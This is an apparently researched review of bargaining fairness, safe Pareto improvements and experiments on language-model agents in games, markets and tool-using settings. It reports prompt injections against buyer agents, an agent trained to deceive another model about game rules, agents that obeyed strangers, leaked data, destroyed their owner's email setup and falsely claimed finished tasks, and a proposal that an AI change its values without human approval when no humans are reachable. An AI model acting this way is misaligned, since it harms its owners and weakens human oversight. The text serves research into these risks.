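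Probabilistic refusal looks a lot like a threat. A comment on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* describes a responder who uses the same kind of formula to demand $8 out of $10. A proposer who maximises her expected payoff would offer $8. She could instead announce that she will rarely offer $8, which gives the responder a reason to demand less. The commenter calls both strategies threats and adds that threats can be good. Players can use the formula to protect whatever share they insist on, fair or not.

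### When both sides are sincere

These rules deter exploiters by destroying some of the gains from agreement, and those gains are lost even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. If a proposer sincerely thinks 7 of the 10 points is his fair share, he and the responder in the table fail to agree 31% of the time, so together they average 6.9 points instead of 10.

The loss depends on how heavily each side penalises the other. Yudkowsky suggests that a player prepare a list of increasingly unfair bargains, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The other player loses half a point for every point the first gives up. Suppose the second player thinks the fair division of 200 points is 94 and 106, and makes a similar list. The next table shows the best bargain both will accept at different penalties.

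| Points the other must lose for each point given up | First player gets | Second player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 94 | 182 |
| 0.1 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 192.7 |
| 0 | 94 | 100 | 194 |

In the last row, each player gets what the other thinks is its fair share. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed this solution, and it wastes the least. Others replied that a player's claim no longer affects its own payoff, so it is indifferent to how much it leaves for the other. A player with a slight preference for hurting others could claim everything. Even a tiny penalty gives such a player a reason to be fair, if that preference is weak enough.

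*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) generalizes the idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. From the outcomes in every player's fair set, the players choose one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap would make some player better off without making another worse off.

For this to work, the fair sets must overlap. Garrabrant requires that whatever the others do, each player has at least one response that it considers fair to itself. These fair responses must form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two fair responses is also fair, and they must not change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an outcome in which each player's behaviour is one of its own fair responses to the others, so that outcome is in every fair set. The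 overlap is closed and bounded, so it contains a best outcome for the first player. If several tie, the players can pick the best of those for the second player, and so on, which gives a Pareto optimal outcome.

Garrabrant's examples use the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, both cooperate fully and get 1. In the next example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall 0.1 points short of 0.8. The best outcome both accept gives each about 0.77, so a small disagreement about fairness makes each player lose nearly a quarter of what it would earn from full cooperation.

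A player here would gain by moderating its claim even if the other didn't do the same. If the first player came to think 1 each was fair, with the same penalty, it would get about 0.79 and the other about 0.98. The first player would gain because the other's fair set limits its payoff, and that limit rises when the other does better.

Fair sets don't protect a player that never considers itself exploited. In Garrabrant's last example, one player is an unconditional cooperator that considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner. Every outcome in which the first player cooperates is then acceptable to both players and Pareto optimal, including the one where the cooperator gets −1 and its partner gets 2.

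### Making clashes less harmful

Players may never agree on what is fair, so some researchers try to limit the damage when players' demands clash. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, published a research agenda on these changes in April 2026.

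An agent can give its successor a surrogate goal, which is a new goal the agent doesn't otherwise care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead of the real one. Suppose a threatener demands 4 points, and the target gives in 60% of the time. When the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 10 points and the threatener loses 2. The target averages −6.4 and the threatener 1.6. If the target is just as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate goal, and carrying out that threat loses the threatener 1 point and does the target no real harm, the target averages −2.4 and the threatener 2. Both do better because the threatener gets its way as often as before, but a failed threat does less damage to each of them.

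Another kind is renegotiation. In the Center's example, two AI systems are bargaining over whose values a more powerful successor will have. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause that if their demands clash and the other has a similar clause, they will fight for control without the device. They would still fail to agree, but both prefer that fight to the device being set off.

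The main difficulty is that people take more risks when accidents do less harm. Suppose a safety device turns a crash in Chicken into a scrape, so that each driver gets −3 instead of −10. If everyone drives as before, nobody is worse off. But Alice may not. If she thinks 20% of drivers always dare, then without the device she swerves, because swerving gives her −1 and daring gives her an expected −2. With the device, daring gives her an expected −0.6, so she dares. A driver who always dares used to get 0 against her and now gets −3, so he has no reason to agree to the device.

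To win his agreement, Alice has to show that the device won't make her more demanding. The Center describes two versions of this condition. "Participation independence" means that an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. "Foreknowledge independence" means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that would have asked for 50% with that foreknowledge, but now asks for 60% whether or not the other side takes part, meets only the first condition. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

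Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. The agenda describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which all agents will want to use the same one. That improvement leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. For example, if two agents each demand 60% of a resource, each gets at least 40%. An agent that raises its demand to 70% can cut the other's guarantee to 30%, but its own stays at 40%.

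The result assumes that agents can't influence each other's commitments, and that each can check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. It also assumes that agents don't expect anyone who refuses to take part to bargain harder against those who take part. The Center plans to find out how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

It also worries that early decisions could rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone considers them. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. It also plans to write a case for why AI companies should keep such options open where they would give up little by doing so.

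The agenda includes tests of whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and benchmarks for how well models can help with the research. The Center says that, anecdotally, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas. It is cautious about trying to correct the models' behaviour, because a model that learned to delay commitments in general might delay the ones that make safe Pareto improvements possible.

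## Language-model agents that meet exploiters

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do, such as which move to make in a game, how to answer an email or what to buy for its owner. Developers train these models to help their users, but that helpfulness can work against an agent's owner when the agent deals with strangers or with other people's agents. The agents in the experiments below see only the other side's moves and messages, so they can't check its code as the programs in open-source games do.

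### Tournaments between models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of two language models and of ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Every player met every other. Play ran for five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next. Before each move, a model saw the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after the current round.

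Tit for tat can sustain cooperation only if the chance of the game continuing is above 2/3, which holds when the chance of it ending is 10% or 25% but not when it is 75%. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost the same when the match had a 10% chance of ending. When the chance was 75%, Gemini defected nearly every time, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more than before. The models had to explain their moves, and in one explanation GPT-4o-mini mentioned the 75% chance and then chose to cooperate to build trust. A high cooperation rate in one setting therefore doesn't show whether a model cooperates because doing so raises its score or out of habit.

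GPT-4o-mini had no copies left by the third phase of the 75% tournament, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. Their scores were much closer, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o-mini. The selection rule squared each strategy's relative score, rounded the results to whole copies and gave any vacant places to the highest scorer, so a small lead could grow quickly. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

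The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped all the fixed strategies except a random player and one that guesses its opponent's strategy by Bayes' rule. The next table shows how often each model cooperated after a betrayal (it cooperated and the other player defected) and after mutual defection. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, assuming the rates would stay the same against a player that always defects.

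| Model | Cooperates after a betrayal | Cooperates after mutual defection | Model's average against a constant defector | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% | 0.49 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 16.3% | 0.76 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% | 0.86 | 1.57 |

All three would score below their security level of 1. Constant defection would score more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation only against Claude 3 Haiku. Its forgiveness did not hurt it in this tournament, where it went from four copies to five while GPT-4o-mini fell from four to three. But the models might forgive less against less cooperative opponents. When GPT-4o-mini played the fixed strategies at the same 10% ending chance, it cooperated after only 15.5% of betrayals.

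Gemini was the most likely to keep exploiting a cooperator. It rarely defected first, cooperating 99% of the time after mutual cooperation. But after a successful defection, it returned to cooperation only 15.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 64.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. At these rates, Gemini would earn about 3.10 points a round against an unconditional cooperator, and its partner would earn 2.86.

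Results like these date quickly, and companies have released several generations of models since. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical human player, while its successor GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after the other player defected once. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an older tournament study with four newer models from three companies and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models have become more alike in competitive play but still differ in how they cooperate.

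The bias towards cooperation may also be specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models in several social dilemmas, including a public goods game and one in which players gain by undercutting each other. When players could see each other's past behaviour, all the models except the Gemini ones took advantage of others in 50% to 100% of cases in the first round of these two games. Models also cooperated less with players that had just cooperated than with players that had no history yet, which is the opposite of what a conditional cooperator would do.

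In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five agents played six standard games for ten rounds and could announce their moves in advance. When the researchers mixed models from different companies, the models treated announcements differently. Some earned less than others from the start, and the gap didn't close in later rounds. The researchers warn that a group's overall cooperation rate can hide this gap, and that their deception figures don't apply to deployed systems.

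*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) added persistent defectors to groups of agents and found that cooperation and average payoffs differed from those in ordinary groups through all five rounds. But its cooperation rate includes the defectors' own moves, so part of the difference in cooperation doesn't reflect how the other agents responded.

### What training does to cooperation

The models in these tournaments had general training but no practice at the game. Companies, however, increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two agents each learn this way from their own payoffs. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games, and all of them ended up playing greedily. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model initially scored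 above the payoff for mutual defection but lost that advantage during training.

Their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, works as follows:

1. Each of two players gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.
2. The players send each other one message each.
3. Both say at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.
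4. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round.

If the players tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five and averages 27.5 points. A player can guarantee that average by always asking for all ten, so 27.5 is its security level.

Piche and colleagues compared three ways of training a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In ordinary training, each agent learns from its own payoff, and in joint-reward training, it learns from the sum of both players' payoffs. In Advantage Alignment, the form of opponent shaping described earlier, agents learn to repay good and bad treatment in kind. Only the Advantage Alignment agents also practised against older versions of themselves.

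| First agent and second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint-reward and joint-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint-reward and ordinary | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and joint-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and ordinary | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Joint-reward agents do best among themselves, but a greedy partner pushes them 10 points below their security level. An Advantage Alignment agent loses only 1.3 points to the same partner and gets most of the benefit of cooperation when it plays with other agents of its kind. It also somewhat exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. Without the shaping term, agents went back to greedy play in all three games, even when they practised against the older versions.

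To look for exploiters directly, the researchers then froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, and trained a Qwen 7B agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it claimed the coins by misstating which hand beat which, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both targets were using low reasoning effort, so they might have caught more of the false claims with more reasoning.

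A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it rather than exploit it. This is encouraging, but failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists, as the M-FOS experiments with LOLA showed.

The method is also unreliable so far. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires information about how well each move turned out for the other agent. A company could share this between copies of its own model, but a competitor might not provide it. Telling an untrained model to play something like tit for tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

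Ordinary training can also leave a model open to exploitation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* paired a naive learner with a shaper, both using Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The learner updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five of the learner's updates, and it could see running totals of each outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection pays 1, the shaper finished with 3.96 points a round and the learner with 0.10. Two naive learners playing each other each got 1. Giving one of them a summary of past play did not produce this exploitation.

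The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady so that the learner kept cooperating, and finally lowered it almost to zero. This worked even on learners that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time, although they needed a longer period of encouragement. By the end, the learner cooperated in almost every round even though the shaper almost never did. One possible reason is that a learner that hardly ever defects has little chance to discover that defecting would earn a higher payoff.

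The same technique can help the learner. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, it taught the learner to cooperate, and the learner averaged 2.86. In Stag Hunt, an assurance game, a shaper raised both players' averages from 1.30 to 3.96. The study used one very small model, limited to a single word per move, so it didn't test how well larger models could shape each other in conversation.

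### Buyers under pressure

In a market, an exploiter can mislead an agent during a sale without changing how the agent learns. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Agents acting for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In one version, each customer wants certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with certain amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order is worth something to the customer only if it meets every requirement, and the customer's agent is told to find the cheapest order that does.

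To test manipulation, the researchers let some businesses put false material in their descriptions, such as fake awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injections (text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent). They then counted the payments that went to these businesses.

| Buyer's model | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect from any tactic |
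| GPT-4.1 | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect, except from the stronger prompt injection |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection often captured all payments; ordinary persuasion also worked |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 4B | The same, with particular weakness to fake awards and reviews |

Payments measure how much business the manipulators won, but not how much worse off the customers were, since a dishonest restaurant might still have served the right food at a fair price.

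Every model, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first offer it received. They chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this without lying, by answering faster than its competitors and charging more.

When the market's search results showed agents 100 businesses instead of three, total customer welfare fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list made agents more likely to receive a poor offer early and accept it. A seller with poor offers would profit from this behaviour, although no exploiter took part in the test.

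They suggest several defences, including systems for establishing trust, guardrails in the market and human approval for important purchases, but didn't test any of them. The agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a customer who had a bad experience with a business couldn't avoid it later.

Negotiation experiments suggest a similar weakness. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents play a conquest game in which each player has a secret goal and can make private deals with the others. The agents accepted 67.6% of deals without making a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for human players. The humans were also much less reliable partners, so an agent that expects people to keep their word as often as it does will trust them too much. New prompts based on these differences raised the agents' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Of these studies, this one comes closest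 to testing a defence for a negotiator, although a higher win rate doesn't prove that the agents became harder to exploit.

### Agents with real tools

In all these experiments, the worst possible outcome was a low score or a bad purchase in a simulation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents that could do real damage. In February 2026, they set up six agents with email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to trick or break them.

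The study's timeline lists eight harmful cases, four defensive cases and four about behaviour in the community of agents and people. The harmful behaviour included obeying people other than their owners, revealing sensitive information, taking destructive actions and using computing resources without limit. Some agents were vulnerable to impersonation. Others said they had finished a task when they had not. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

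In one case, a stranger asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After the stranger had approved the step twice, the agent reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail. In trying to help the stranger, it harmed its owner. Before considering whether the stranger would cooperate in return, as a conditional cooperator would, the agent needed to check who was making the request and whether that person had the authority to make it.

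Shapira and colleagues also report failed attempts to exploit the agents, but these can't be combined with the harmful cases to estimate how often agents resist. They chose their method to find weaknesses. One clear example is enough to show a weakness, but showing that an agent is safe would take far more evidence. They also gave some agents wide powers over their machines and did not follow the software's security recommendations, which say that strangers should not be able to write to an agent directly. A more careful owner could have prevented some of the agents' failures.

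### Whether the tests predict deployed behaviour

Unlike the market and email experiments, the Prisoner's Dilemma does not resemble the jobs that companies want agents to do, and models have probably read a great deal about it. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recalling this material was of limited use in their tournaments because match lengths were random and the opponents included other language models. But textbooks recommend defecting when a game is likely to end soon, so when Gemini switched to defection, it could have been recalling that advice or working it out for itself. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the moves A and B, though a model might still recognise the payoffs.

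The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* sets out four reasons why cooperation in such games is poor evidence about real behaviour:

- The games are too simple, and in more complex ones it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.
- Changes in wording that have nothing to do with the payoffs can change what a model does.
- Models that are bad at pursuing goals may cooperate because they can't see how to gain by defecting. They could become less cooperative as they improve.
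- Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

For the third point, the Foundation relies on a 2024 study, and newer models may be better strategists. If they are, older reports of cooperation are less reassuring, since the agents in them might just have missed chances to exploit others.

Researchers can test how wording affects an agent's play. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes varying only the agent's persona, its instructions and the way it receives its memory of past rounds in an otherwise unchanged ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) applies a similar test to GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. If a model stops cooperating with tit for tat because the layout of its instructions changed, its earlier cooperation is weak evidence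 of its strategy.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an internal mechanism that holds back equilibrium play. The researchers could adjust this mechanism, and they warn that pushing it towards equilibrium play makes an agent more exploitative in negotiations and auctions. The finding supports the idea that some cooperation comes from a general tendency that the model could have overridden. It also means that someone with access to a model's internals could turn a cooperative agent into an exploiter.

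The Foundation proposes that researchers study the properties that produce cooperation instead of scoring whole games. They would measure how strongly an agent has a given property and, separately, how that property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents. The properties it lists include whether an agent can judge who is trustworthy, what it assumes about strangers, whether it keeps commitments when that is costly, and whether it protects itself from exploiters. The Foundation also distinguishes what an agent can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). For example, an agent may be able to deceive but seldom do so.

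Researchers could test one property with many different tasks, some of them hard to recognise as tests, to see whether an agent accepts false claims because it can't detect them or because it has a habit of agreeing. These two faults need different remedies, and a low score in Trust-and-Split doesn't distinguish them. However, the Foundation acknowledges that leaving out a property or defining it badly could undermine the analysis, and that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another.

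For this reason, it would keep game experiments as a way to check predictions. Suppose separate tests show that one model readily trusts strangers and another doesn't. Researchers could predict which will lose more to a constant defector, then have both play against one. Games suit this because the payoffs are exact, so anyone can see whether an agent fell below its security level and how much its partner gained. They also help compare training methods, as Piche and colleagues did, because a model can play the same game with the same instructions before and after training.
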